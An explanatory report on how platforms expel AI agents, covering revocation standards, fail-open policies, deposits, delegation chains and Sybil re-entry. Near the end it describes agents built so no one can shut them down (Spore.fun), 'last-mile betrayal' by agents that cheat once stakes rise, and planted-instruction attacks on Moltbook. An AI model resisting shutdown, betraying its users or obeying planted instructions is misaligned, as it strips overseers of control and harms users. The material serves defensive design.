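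Many hosts are also outside both laws. A hotel that takes bookings only for its own rooms, or a shop like Burzio's that sells only its own stationery, isn't an intermediary between other people. It can turn away an agent without a statement of reasons, subject to its contracts and other laws, such as those against discrimination. For the typical shopping agent, then, the law is closer to the diplomatic rule than the DSA's reputation suggests.

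### Should a host have to explain?

Secrecy helps a host catch fraud. If a shop notices that one gang's agents always wait exactly 1.3 seconds before paying, and gives this as the reason for expelling them, the gang will vary the pauses by the next day. The shop also has to act quickly. If 200 fraudulent agents each place an order every minute, they will place 12,000 in an hour, so the shop can't give them even 30 minutes' notice. As with spying, the shop may have good grounds for suspicion long before it has proof.

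But a host that never explains its decisions won't learn about many of its mistakes. In the example above, the filter flagged five honest users for each fraudster. An honest user can't answer the charge if the host tells them only that "you have violated our terms". If the host tells them that their agent cancelled 40 bookings on 3 March, they can show that it was another account, or discover that someone has hijacked the agent. An operator also needs a description of a fault in order to repair it.

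The other objection is that a host may act out of self-interest. A marketplace may want to expel a rival's agent for commercial reasons and cite "security" instead, which outsiders can't check. One test is whether the host will say what would change its mind. If it objects that an agent doesn't identify itself, it should be willing to say that it will admit the agent once the agent does so. A host that adds a new objection each time the operator meets the last one probably never intended to admit the agent.

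The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the host can act at once and explain afterwards. It could suspend an agent without notice, then give the user and the operator the dates and transactions within a few days without revealing its detection methods. If the operator appeals, an independent reviewer could see those methods in confidence. The DSA already has a similar exception, under which platforms owe no statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

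Permanent expulsion without stated reasons is harder to justify, because the emergency is over by then. The diplomatic rule is tolerable partly because an expelled envoy usually keeps a job and a salary, and the embassy stays open. But expulsion from a platform may cut a user off from orders, refunds and years of purchases, and a small operator may lose most of its business.

### Asking the operator to withdraw its agent

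A host could ask an operator to withdraw its agent, much as a state can require another state to recall an envoy. Amazon asked Meta to do this before blocking Meta's agent, Muse, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Unlike a state told to recall its envoy, Meta had no duty to agree.

Recall would be useful because an operator can often keep its agent off a platform better than the host can. Meta, for example, knows which requests come from Muse and could make the agent decline every task on Amazon, whereas a filter run by Amazon might also block human customers.

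A contract can impose on operators the duty that the treaty imposes on states. When an operator registers with a host, it could promise to disable a named user's agent within an hour of a report, withdraw a faulty version within a day, preserve its logs and compensate the host for proven losses. This covers only operators that want to register, and an operator that believes its agent needs no permission to enter has no reason to sign.

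### Retaliation between platforms

Governments expel diplomats sparingly because other governments can expel theirs in return. Some technology companies are in the same position. Amazon runs agents that buy from other shops, Google runs both Google-Agent and YouTube, and Meta owns social networks where retailers advertise.

Google and Amazon had a similar dispute over devices. Amazon refused to sell some of Google's products, including its Chromecast video player, and didn't offer Prime Video on Chromecast. In December 2017 Google announced that it would pull YouTube from Amazon's Fire TV and Echo Show, citing a "lack of reciprocity". The companies settled, and the official YouTube app returned to Fire TV in 2019. Retaliation may have helped bring about the settlement, but in the meantime Fire TV owners lost the app because of a dispute they had no part in.

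Reciprocity protects companies only from others that need something from them. Burzio could refuse Amazon's orders, but Amazon would lose little. A shop may hesitate to expel Google's agent even when it has good reason to, because it relies on Google's search engine for customers and fears, rightly or wrongly, that its ranking would suffer. Small hosts could try to act together, as Britain's allies did in 2018, but competitors that agree to shut out the same operator risk breaking the law against group boycotts, so it is safer for each to decide separately.

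### Deposits and lawsuits

A deposit would give even a small host some leverage over operators. If operators had to deposit ten cents per user with a neutral company, the one with a million users would deposit $100,000, enough to cover the $60,000 that its 200 fraudulent agents cost the shop. It would have to replace the $60,000 to remain admitted, so it would have a reason to check its users more carefully. The neutral company should decide disputed claims, because otherwise the shop could charge its ordinary losses to the operator.

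The same formula works badly for newcomers. A start-up with 2,000 users would deposit $200, which doesn't cover a single $300 fraud. A high minimum deposit would solve that but keep out many honest start-ups, so insurance might suit them better.

Unlike envoys, operators have no immunity from suit. A host can keep an operator's honest users and still sue the operator or the user who committed the fraud, and the police can investigate both. Hosts therefore have a weaker claim than governments to be allowed to expel without giving reasons.

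A $300 loss is rarely worth a lawsuit, and the operator may be abroad or have no money. Suing makes sense for a marketplace with thousands of similar losses, but a single shop will usually block the agent instead. Operators can also sue. A host that expels an operator without the notice it promised may have to pay for the business the operator lost.

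## Making a revocation take effect

The owner of a shop with one web server can block an agent in a minute by adding its operator's name to a list. The server then refuses the agent's next request. A hotel chain has more to do, because it may run hundreds of servers and its partners may accept the same credentials. Each server that controls whether an agent gets in is a checkpoint. Many checkpoints save time by storing a record that they have accepted an agent, and they keep admitting it until they receive notice of the expulsion.

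### Four ways to stop a revoked credential

The most direct method is for each checkpoint to query the issuer every time an agent uses a credential. A revocation then takes effect at the next request. But every request has to wait for an answer, the issuer learns where each agent goes, and the checkpoint gets no answer when the issuer's server is down. The load is also heavy, since a million agents that each make ten requests a minute would generate about 167,000 queries a second.

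The issuer can instead publish a list of revoked credentials for checkpoints to download. *Token Status List (TSL)*, by Looker, Bastian and Bormann, gives each token a numbered place in a row of bits, and the issuer revokes a token by changing its bit. At one bit each, a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. The checkpoint downloads the whole row, so the issuer can't tell which agent the checkpoint is looking up. The draft had passed review by November 2026 and was waiting for publication as an internet standard.

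A downloaded list goes out of date. According to review comments at the IETF, the issuer can state how many seconds a service may keep a copy before it should fetch a new one. If the limit is 15 minutes, a token revoked just after a download may work for nearly 15 more minutes.

An issuer that knows which services accept its credentials can send them a message as soon as it revokes a credential. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final standards for such messages in September 2025. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that let a service reduce the access of "human or robotic users", including one that reports the end of a session. These messages can arrive within seconds, but the issuer and the service must have set up the connection beforehand. Software from different makers may not work together yet. The profile meant to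 ensure compatibility still needed changes in September 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

The last method is to issue credentials that expire quickly. A checkpoint needs only a clock to refuse an expired token, so no revocation message has to reach it. But honest agents must keep renewing their tokens. A million agents with hour-long tokens need about 280 renewals a second, and with five-minute tokens they need about 3,300. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access before it recovers.

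A time limit is also loose for software that can act hundreds of times in a few seconds. South recommends limiting the number of operations as well. A token good for 20 operations can't be used for more, however late the revocation arrives, as long as all checkpoints share one count. If 50 checkpoints each kept their own count, the same token would allow 1,000 operations.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten designs in a simulation with 1,000 checkpoints, 20% of which could not receive notices by the usual route. Each checkpoint needed 600 messages when checkpoints asked a central service about every request. When the issuer pushed notices and checkpoints had a second way to get the ones they missed, each needed about eight messages and wrongly admitted 0.9 requests on average. Checkpoints that read a signed log every ten seconds needed six messages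 but wrongly admitted about 51 requests.

The push design needed more messages as the fault spread. With half of the checkpoints cut off, it needed 9.5 messages per checkpoint, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. The designs were simplified models, so real products may differ a good deal.

### What browsers learned from web certificates

Web browsers dealt with revocation long before AI agents did. A website's certificate can last for months, and anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers detect that the issuer has revoked it. For years most browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the issuer whether a certificate had been revoked.

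Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) why this gave people little protection. A browser often can't reach the issuer. Airport Wi-Fi, for example, may block every site except its own sign-in page until the traveller signs in. That page would have stopped working if browsers had required an answer from the issuer, so they accepted the certificate when no answer came. But an attacker who could intercept someone's connection to a website could usually block the check too, and the browser would then accept a revoked certificate.

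The checks were also slow, typically taking about 0.3 seconds, and they let the issuer see which sites a person visited. Chrome therefore planned to drop them and push a short list of important revocations to every browser. The list was harder to defeat, because an attacker would have to block every update from the moment of the revocation, rather than a single online check during the attack.

Other browsers continued to request a certificate's revocation status and to accept the certificate if no response came. In 2014 a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many websites, which had to replace their certificates. According to Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, all browsers still accepted a revoked certificate by default if the status request failed.

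Website owners could choose a stricter option called Must-Staple. The site sent its certificate together with a recent signed answer from the issuer, and browsers that supported the option refused the certificate if the answer was missing. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that this was unpopular because an outage of the issuer's status service, which the site's owner did not control, could take the site down too.

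Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, scheduled requests for Must-Staple to fail from 7 May 2025 and switched off its OCSP service on 6 August. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, but the service was also a burden to run, answering about 340 billion requests a month at its busiest that year.

Published lists have meanwhile become much better. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox now downloads a compressed record of all revoked certificates, about four million of them. Firefox updates the record every 12 hours, downloading 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's daily list was twice that size but contained only about 35,000 revocations, because Google included only those it thought important. Mozilla found that about half of all revocations come without a reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Because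 Firefox checks its own copy, it doesn't need an answer from the issuer and doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting.

Firefox is good evidence that revocation can work on a very large scale. But Mozilla controls the software that checks the certificates, and public logs record the certificates it has to cover. Hosts, by contrast, check agents with software from many companies. No public log records agents' credentials, and such a log might reveal which services a person's agent uses.

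Issuers and browser makers have also decided to rely more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where they agree on common rules, voted to shorten certificates' lifetimes. *Ballot SC081v3* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour and five abstained, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. The Forum argued that status services were often slow, incomplete or unreachable, whereas expiry dates were "incredibly reliable". The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 on 15 March 2027 and 47 on 15 March 2029.

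Part of the delay comes from the time issuers take to act, which distributing revocations faster does not shorten. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* give an issuer 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that somebody else has the private key. If a website misuses its certificate, the issuer has up to five days. The Forum acknowledged in a ballot that issuers do not consistently meet such deadlines.

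The rules do not require issuers to revoke the shortest-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt offers one that lasts 160 hours, and its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* calls revocation "an unreliable system". Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* states that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, which it will cut to 45 by February 2028. Even 160 hours would be far too long for an agent's access token, because an agent that acts ten times a minute could act 96,000 times before the token expired.

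Issuers of agent credentials could copy another of the Forum's rules, which requires every certificate issuer to have a plan for revoking many certificates at once, including up-to-date customer contact details, and to test the plan every year. If a thief stole the signing key of an agent credential issuer, the issuer might have to replace the credentials of millions of agents in a day.

The Forum forbids issuers to list a web certificate as suspended. A host that wants to keep an agent out for a week should therefore change the agent's permissions in its own records and leave the certificate alone.

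### When the status service is down

If a checkpoint can't find out whether an agent's credential is still valid, it must either refuse the agent (failing closed) or let it in (failing open). Browsers mostly failed open, because people would not have used a browser that stopped working whenever an issuer had technical trouble.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests a minute from agents, one of them from an agent with a revoked credential, and the status service goes down for 30 minutes. If the shop fails closed, it turns away 29,970 legitimate requests to stop 30 bad ones, which would get through if it failed open. When most requests are searches, failing open looks much less harmful.

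That calculation assumes the outage is an accident. A thief with a revoked token might cause an outage or wait for one, then send as many orders as possible while it lasts. If the shop fails closed instead, anyone who can knock out the status service can lock out every honest agent. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, legitimate agents lost 20% of their access under a design that checked every request and failed closed.

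A hotel can set a separate policy for each action. It can keep answering searches, since an expelled agent learns little from public prices. It should refuse to show bookings, which contain personal data. For a new booking, it can hold the room for an hour and ask the guest to confirm in the hotel's own app, which does not depend on the status service. Liu and colleagues do not recommend a single policy, but suggest that an agent doing high-risk work could pause until the checkpoints have confirmed the revocation.

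The hotel can also keep using its last copy of a list for a limited time. If it normally downloads the list every 15 minutes but accepts copies up to an hour old, its customers won't notice a 30-minute outage. If the issuer revokes an agent's credential during the outage, the hotel will keep accepting it for at most an hour.

### How many actions get through

A host can estimate how much an agent will do after the issuer revokes its token. Suppose the agent takes *r* actions a minute. A share *p* of the checkpoints receive notice of the revocation after *d* minutes, and the others accept the token until it expires. Tokens last *L* minutes. The revocation may come at any point in a token's life, so on average half of that life remains. The expected number of actions after revocation is then about

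*r* × [*pd* + (1 − *p*) × *L*/2].

The table uses ten actions a minute and a delay of half a minute.

| Token lifetime | Checkpoints notified | Calculation | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | 10 × 30 | 300 |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 10 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30) | About 35 |
| 5 minutes | None | 10 × 2.5 | 25 |
| 5 minutes | 90% | 10 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5) | 7 |

When tokens last an hour and notices reach 90% of checkpoints, 30 of the 35 actions go through the checkpoints that miss the notice. Making the notices instant would prevent only four or five actions, while reaching 95% of checkpoints would cut the total to about 20. Five-minute tokens without notices do better than hour-long tokens with them.

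The formula assumes that the agent spreads its actions evenly over the checkpoints. A thief who discovered a checkpoint that had missed the notice would send every action there. With an hour-long token, the thief could take 300 actions on average, or 600 if the token was new. The formula also assumes that the agent works at a steady pace, that the checkpoints' clocks are right, and that nobody renews the token after the revocation. It slightly overstates the total for very short tokens, because some of them expire before the notice arrives.

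It also counts every action alike, although seven searches cost a hotel almost nothing and seven payments of $480 come to $3,360. And it leaves out everything the agent did before the issuer revoked the token. If the hotel took two hours to notice the abuse, the agent would already have acted 1,200 times. A hotel that has cut its token lifetime to five minutes would therefore gain more from noticing abuse sooner than from shortening the lifetime again.

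### Why a delivered notice may change nothing

The share *p* should count only the checkpoints that start refusing the agent. An issuer that pushes notices usually can't see which checkpoints do. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the standard for pushed notices by Backman, Jones and colleagues, has the recipient reply that the transmission succeeded or failed. According to an earlier IETF draft, the sender no longer needs to keep the notice after a successful reply, so it may have nothing to resend if the recipient then fails to pass the notice on.

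Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, numbered C0 to C5. They describe gateways to an agent's tools, which are checkpoints as this report uses the term.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows about it |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed notice for delivery | The notice may not arrive |
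| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may lose it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | The receiver may not pass it to its checkpoints |
| C4 | Every checkpoint has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | A faulty checkpoint may still let something through |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | The agent may get in later, or through a checkpoint nobody listed |

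They call a revocation complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every listed checkpoint has returned a receipt, and no forbidden action has taken effect by the end of the period. Stages C1 to C3 show progress but don't count towards completion.

Two revocations can be identical up to C3 and still end differently. In the first, every checkpoint refuses the agent. In the second, one checkpoint gets no message from the receiver and lets an action through. An observer who sees only the first four stages has the same evidence in both cases, so must give the same verdict. "Complete" would be wrong in the second case, and any other verdict would fail to recognise that the first succeeded. To tell the cases apart, the observer needs evidence from the checkpoints themselves or some stronger guarantee about how they behave.

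Expiry can provide such a guarantee. If every checkpoint has an accurate clock and refuses expired tokens, the host knows that a five-minute token is useless after five minutes, even if no checkpoint has sent a receipt.

#### The test with 16 machines

Liu and colleagues tested the argument on 16 machines rented from Amazon's cloud, eight of which were checkpoints. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent each revocation notice to two receivers, and each receiver was supposed to pass it on to four checkpoints. The researchers then attempted 225 actions, each of which would create a file or add a row to a database. They could count which actions had taken effect by inspecting the files and the database, without relying on the checkpoints' reports.

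When everything worked, the checkpoints refused all 225 actions. The researchers then blocked only the connection between the second receiver and its four checkpoints. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender saw a successful delivery, but those four checkpoints admitted all 112 actions they handled. As a result, 49.78% of the actions took effect after a revocation that looked successful. Once the researchers restored the connection, the checkpoints refused all 225 again.

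Liu and colleagues repeated this sequence 30 times, then 30 more times on another 16 machines, with identical counts. The repetition adds less evidence than it seems to, because the set-up fixed the result: cutting off checkpoints that handle 112 actions lets 112 actions through. They warn against reading 49.78% as an incident rate. The test is convincing evidence that a delivery report can look perfect during such a failure, but it doesn't show how often real services fail this way.

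The test also used a single cloud region, an experimental Keycloak feature and connecting software that the researchers wrote themselves. They got the same result, 112 of 225, on one machine with a different program making the decisions, so the failure does not depend on their checkpoint code.

#### The test with a live agent

The first test replayed a fixed list of actions, but a real agent reacts when a checkpoint refuses it. Liu and colleagues therefore gave ten file and database tasks to an existing test agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. After the agent's first action, they logged its user out, waited until both receivers had confirmed the notice, and then let the agent continue choosing its own actions.

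In 20 runs where the revocation notice reached the checkpoints, the agent tried 31 more actions. The checkpoints blocked all of them, and nothing changed in the files or the database. In 20 runs where the notice stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more tool calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed something. In four of these runs, nothing changed after the revocation, either because the agent stopped or because its later calls altered nothing.

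The agent made far fewer attempts when checkpoints refused it, so dividing 344 by 31 would not measure how much harm a revocation prevents. The agent was also not very competent: across 60 runs, including 20 with no revocation, it completed its task only four times. A stronger agent might look for other ways in after a refusal, or finish its task before the revocation arrived.

#### Checking for completion

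The researchers also wrote a program that monitors the stages and declares a revocation complete only when all the evidence is in. A late receipt does not erase a forbidden action that has already taken effect. They tested the program on eight invented cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete, and a rule that stopped at C4 was wrong about five. The program made no mistakes, but the researchers had designed both it and the cases, so this is more a check of their code than a field test.

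The program needs a full list of checkpoints, which a hotel chain may not have if a booking partner has added a server without telling it. Storing the evidence also takes time. The paper's version took 3.8 seconds to record receipts from 1,024 checkpoints, which is tolerable for an occasional expulsion but slow for a service that revokes thousands of tokens a minute.

A smaller host can get much of the benefit by testing the revoked credential. After expelling an agent, it can send a harmless request with the agent's old token to each of its own and its partners' servers. Any server that answers normally has missed the notice. To do this safely, the host needs a token it is entitled to use, such as one it issued to a test account and revoked in the same way.

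### Ending a session and removing a registration

Revoking a token does not always end the agent's access. A service that uses short-lived access tokens usually also issues a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the agent exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. If the hotel ends a session but leaves the refresh token valid, the agent can return a second later. Expiry keeps an expelled agent out only if the issuer refuses to renew its tokens.

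An agent with no valid tokens may still have a registration, the record a service uses to identify it and determine what it may request. South distinguishes revocation, which stops the agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which removes its identity and all its entitlements. He warns that a compromised agent whose registration survives remains a dormant threat, since someone could use the registration to obtain new credentials.

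Ending the session is enough if a guest's agent has finished its task or has only behaved oddly once. After a permanent expulsion, the hotel should also cancel the agent's refresh token, remove its registration and tell any partner that keeps a copy. If the agent can also collect loyalty points at a car-rental company that accepts the hotel's logins, and the hotel deletes the agent only from its own system, the rental company may keep accepting an account that the hotel thinks is closed.

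Large organisations already use SCIM to close employees' accounts when they leave. SCIM is a standard that lets one central system create, change and delete accounts in many others. South describes a proposal to give agents their own kind of SCIM record. When the organisation deleted an agent's record, its central login system would cancel the agent's credentials and notify every connected service, and each service would remove the agent from its access lists. The organisation would also have to decide what happened to any files or accounts the agent owned.

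South says the organisation should purge the agent's identity completely. A host that needs the records for disputes can delete the registration and permissions but keep the logs and the old identifier in a separate archive that checkpoints don't use when granting access.

For consumer agents, the user often requests the deletion. Someone who deletes a shopping agent will probably assume that it has lost access to every shop. The operator should therefore cancel the agent's permissions at each shop before deleting its own record of them, since afterwards it may not know which shops to tell.

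### Permissions already passed to other agents

An agent may have passed on some of its permissions before the host or the user revokes them. For the trip to Lisbon, the user authorised a travel agent, which authorised a hotel-booking agent, which gave a payment agent ten minutes to pay up to $480. Suppose the user cancels the trip at 11:02, and the payment agent's token expires at 11:10. Unless someone also revokes that token, the payment agent has eight minutes to pay for a hotel the user no longer wants.

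Revoking an agent's permission should also cancel every permission that depends on it. If the user withdraws the travel agent's authority, the hotel-booking agent and the payment agent should lose theirs for this trip. If a thief hijacks only the hotel-booking agent, the payment agent should lose the permission it got from that agent, but the travel agent can continue and switch to another hotel-booking agent. The payment agent may also be working for hundreds of other users under separate permissions, and revoking its permission for one trip should not affect those.

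This is fairly simple when one server issues every token in the chain. The server records which token each new one came from, so it can find and cancel all the tokens below the travel agent's. Checkpoints that ask the server will refuse them at once. Those that check only the signature will keep accepting them until they receive a notice or the tokens expire.

Agents can pass on macaroons and biscuits without telling the issuer, so the issuer may not know that the later tokens exist. South calls revocation down such a chain a largely unsolved problem. A partial solution is for every token to carry the identifiers of all the tokens above it. A checkpoint that learns that the travel agent's token has been revoked can then refuse the payment agent too, even though nobody has listed the payment agent's token as revoked. The checkpoint still has to learn about the first revocation and check the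 whole chain each time.

AAuth requires each token to expire no later than the one before it, but this rule helps little here because it only compares the expiry times written in the tokens. When the user revokes the travel agent's permission before Friday's deadline, the expiry times in the later tokens don't change. The hotel-booking agent should therefore issue the payment token only when it is ready to pay.

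When several companies run the agents in a chain, none of them can enforce a revocation across it alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that each organisation deploying agents in a shared environment "loses unilateral reach". The hotel can refuse the payment agent at its own checkpoints, but it cannot delete the token from another company's server or see whether that company has passed the token on again. Before accepting agents that delegate, the hotel could require their operators to forward revocations within a minute and return a receipt from every agent further down the chain.

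## How expelled agents return and what expulsion breaks

Suppose a hotel expels an operator and every checkpoint starts refusing its agents within a second. The people behind the agents still want what they were getting from the hotel, so they may come back under a new name or get somebody else's agent to do the work. The expulsion may also strand honest guests and disrupt services that relied on those agents.

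### Coming back under a new name

A host usually knows an operator only by a web address and a key, and both are much easier to replace than a person's face. Economists noticed this problem in the early days of online communities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who won sympathy in a chat group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. The group found out and drove her away. She joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was banished again, and then moved to another group.

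In each round of their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

Other players can punish a cheat in the next round if names are permanent, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But if new names are free, a cheat can take the two points for cheating and return as a newcomer with a clean record. The players could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistyped move would end cooperation for everyone.

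A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players often cheat a newcomer in the first round, and the newcomer has to put up with it. Anyone who changes names goes through this again. The dues lower the average score from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), where *α* is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. Honest newcomers get cheated too, because nobody can tell them from a cheat with a new name.

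Online traders already impose such dues. A seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. A hotel could ask an unknown agent's user to prepay. It could instead cap the agent's bookings at a low amount but, judging by the model, this would probably waste more, since the newcomer loses business and nobody gains it.

An operator may also hold many identities at once, so that losing one hardly matters. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* gave this tactic its usual name and showed why computers that meet as strangers can't prevent it by themselves. If they ask each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing, someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. All the newcomers would also have to solve their puzzles at the same moment,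 which a shop can't arrange when its visitors arrive all day. Otherwise, one machine could solve puzzles repeatedly under different names.

Recommendations don't solve the problem either. If a shop accepts any agent that five accepted agents vouch for, a cheat with five accepted identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority can ensure that each participant has one identity, except under conditions that no large system meets.

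*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry that has no such authority. It records agents and their reviews on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Between late January and mid-May 2026, people registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description and a working service address. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents. Most of the empty entries were probably placeholders rather than cheats under new names, but they show how little a new identity costs.

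### How large a deposit has to be

Expulsion deters abuse only if a new identity costs more than the abuse brings in. Suppose a dishonest agent gains $2 a day and the host needs 10 days to notice. Each identity then earns $20 before the host expels it. If the host takes a deposit and keeps it on expulsion, the deposit must be more than $20 to make coming back unprofitable. In general,

deposit > gain per day × days until detection.

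The ten-cent deposit per user discussed earlier might cover a shop's average losses, but it is far too small to deter one user who can make $20.

The host won't catch every dishonest agent. If half of them withdraw their deposits and leave just before the host notices, a dishonest agent loses only half its deposit on average, so the deposit must exceed $40. The host can prevent this by returning deposits only after a waiting period. It can also make abuse less profitable. If it detects abuse within two days, a deposit of just over $4 is enough. If it limits what a new agent can gain from abuse to 50 cents a day, just over $5 is enough even when detection takes ten days.

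Deposits also cost honest newcomers money. A start-up with 5,000 agents and a deposit of $21 each would need $105,000. Borrowing that at 10% would cost $10,500 a year, or $2.10 per agent, and the start-up would get the deposit back when it left. An entry fee of the same size would be much harsher, because it would not be refunded. If each agent earned the start-up $1 a month, recovering the fee would take 21 months.

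Deposits are less harsh than fees, but somebody has to decide who forfeits one. Friedman and Resnick note that a fee requires no such decision, which matters where people distrust whoever would make it. A neutral company rather than the host should make that decision for deposits.

No single entry fee suits everyone, because people differ in what they can afford. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee has to be at least 100 to stop a rich player from cheating for one extra point, but a poor player expects to earn only about 10 points before leaving and so would never join. A large company might hardly notice a deposit that keeps out a student who has built an agent at home. A host could let such newcomers choose between paying the deposit and starting with tight limits.

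The calculation also assumes steady abuse. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent behaves well until the stakes are high enough and then cheats once. A $21 deposit won't prevent a single theft of $5,000. The host also needs to limit the value of each transaction, and it can raise that limit if the operator provides insurance.

### One identity for each person

If a registry tied every agent to a legally responsible person, as in the licence-plate scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, a host could expel the person and refuse any agent that person registered later. Counting people instead of agents can make a large difference. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents. Running many agents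 isn't wrong in itself, but if a hotel allowed two open bookings per agent, an owner with 88 agents could hold 176.

Checking people is slow and expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks, but the authority must ensure that each applicant gets only one identity, which in practice means checking by hand or face to face. It also has to find and cancel stolen identities. A determined cheat can also set up a new company, so the registry must record who controls each company as well as its name.

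A host can recognize a returning person without learning their name. Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that a person can get only once in each "arena", such as a network of hotels. If Ana applies for one, the issuer checks who she is and whether she has applied before, then signs her identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The hotels can check the signature and know that she can't get a second identifier. Neither they nor the issuer know which identifier is hers, though the issuer might guess if she used it immediately. If she cheats one hotel, it can warn the others, which it couldn't do if each hotel knew her by a different number.

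But a mistaken expulsion would also apply at every hotel in the network, and Ana couldn't start again. A reliable way to appeal therefore matters more to members as more hosts share an arena.

### Working through an admitted agent

An expelled agent may still be able to reach a platform through another agent. Suppose a hotel expels the operator of an AI travel agent, and the travel agent then passes its bookings to a hotel-booking agent that the hotel still accepts. The hotel sees a valid signature from the hotel-booking agent and may have no way to tell where the booking started.

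Whether this matters depends on why the travel agent was expelled. If it had flooded the site with searches, the hotel has lost nothing, because the hotel-booking agent now sends one orderly request. If its users had been paying with stolen cards, the hotel will now receive those cards through the hotel-booking agent. A host that expels an operator should therefore decide whether it is also refusing work that the operator passes to others.

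The hotel may also blame the wrong operator. Suppose the hotel-booking agent brings in 9,000 bookings a month, nine of them fraudulent. The expelled operator then sends another 1,000 through it, 20 of them fraudulent. The agent's fraud rate rises from 0.1% to 0.29%, and the hotel might expel it too, shutting out thousands of honest guests who book through it.

The simplest remedy is to make the last operator in the chain pay for the losses, whoever started the booking. At $300 per fraud, the 20 additional cases would cost that operator $6,000 a month, giving it good reason to ask where its work comes from. This works even under a system such as Hardt's AAuth, which deliberately hides earlier agents from the host.

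The hotel could also limit how far a booking can be delegated, for example by accepting only agents that work for a guest or for a guest's own agent. This would make bookings easier to trace but exclude honest specialists further down the chain. The hotel would also have to trust the last agent to report correctly who sent it, unless each delegation carries a signature the hotel can check.

After a fraud, the companies involved must piece together who did what. Reid and colleagues point out that each company may have complete records of its own agents and still be unable to match them with anyone else's. They recommend shared identifiers, along with records that each company signs so that it can't quietly change its account later.

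An expelled party might also exploit an admitted agent without its operator's consent, by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Expelling a hijacked agent leaves the attacker free to find another, so the hotel still needs its spending limits and the guest's confirmation.

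### Agents that nobody can recall

A host can ask for an agent to be withdrawn only if the agent has an operator. Some developers have tried to build agents that nobody, including themselves, can switch off. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes how such an agent would work. The agent runs inside a sealed part of a processor and keeps its private keys there, where even the machine's owner can't read them. It pays in cryptocurrency to run on computers that belong to many independent owners, so no single company could shut it down.

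Spore.fun is their strongest case. Its agents hold their own money, issue digital tokens and create new agents. Hu and Rong write that once an agent is running, the developers can neither stop it nor read its keys. People still have considerable influence over the system. Marvin Tong of Phala Network built it, and holders of an agent's tokens vote on its offspring's characteristics, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). The agents also need people to buy their tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a study in which some of the agents survived market pressure and others went extinct.

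The other cases are weaker. Truth Terminal, created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a cryptocurrency launched by its supporters was briefly worth $1 billion. But it depended on its X account, which X could have suspended at any time. Freysa made binding decisions only about whether to pay a prize to people who tried to persuade it to.

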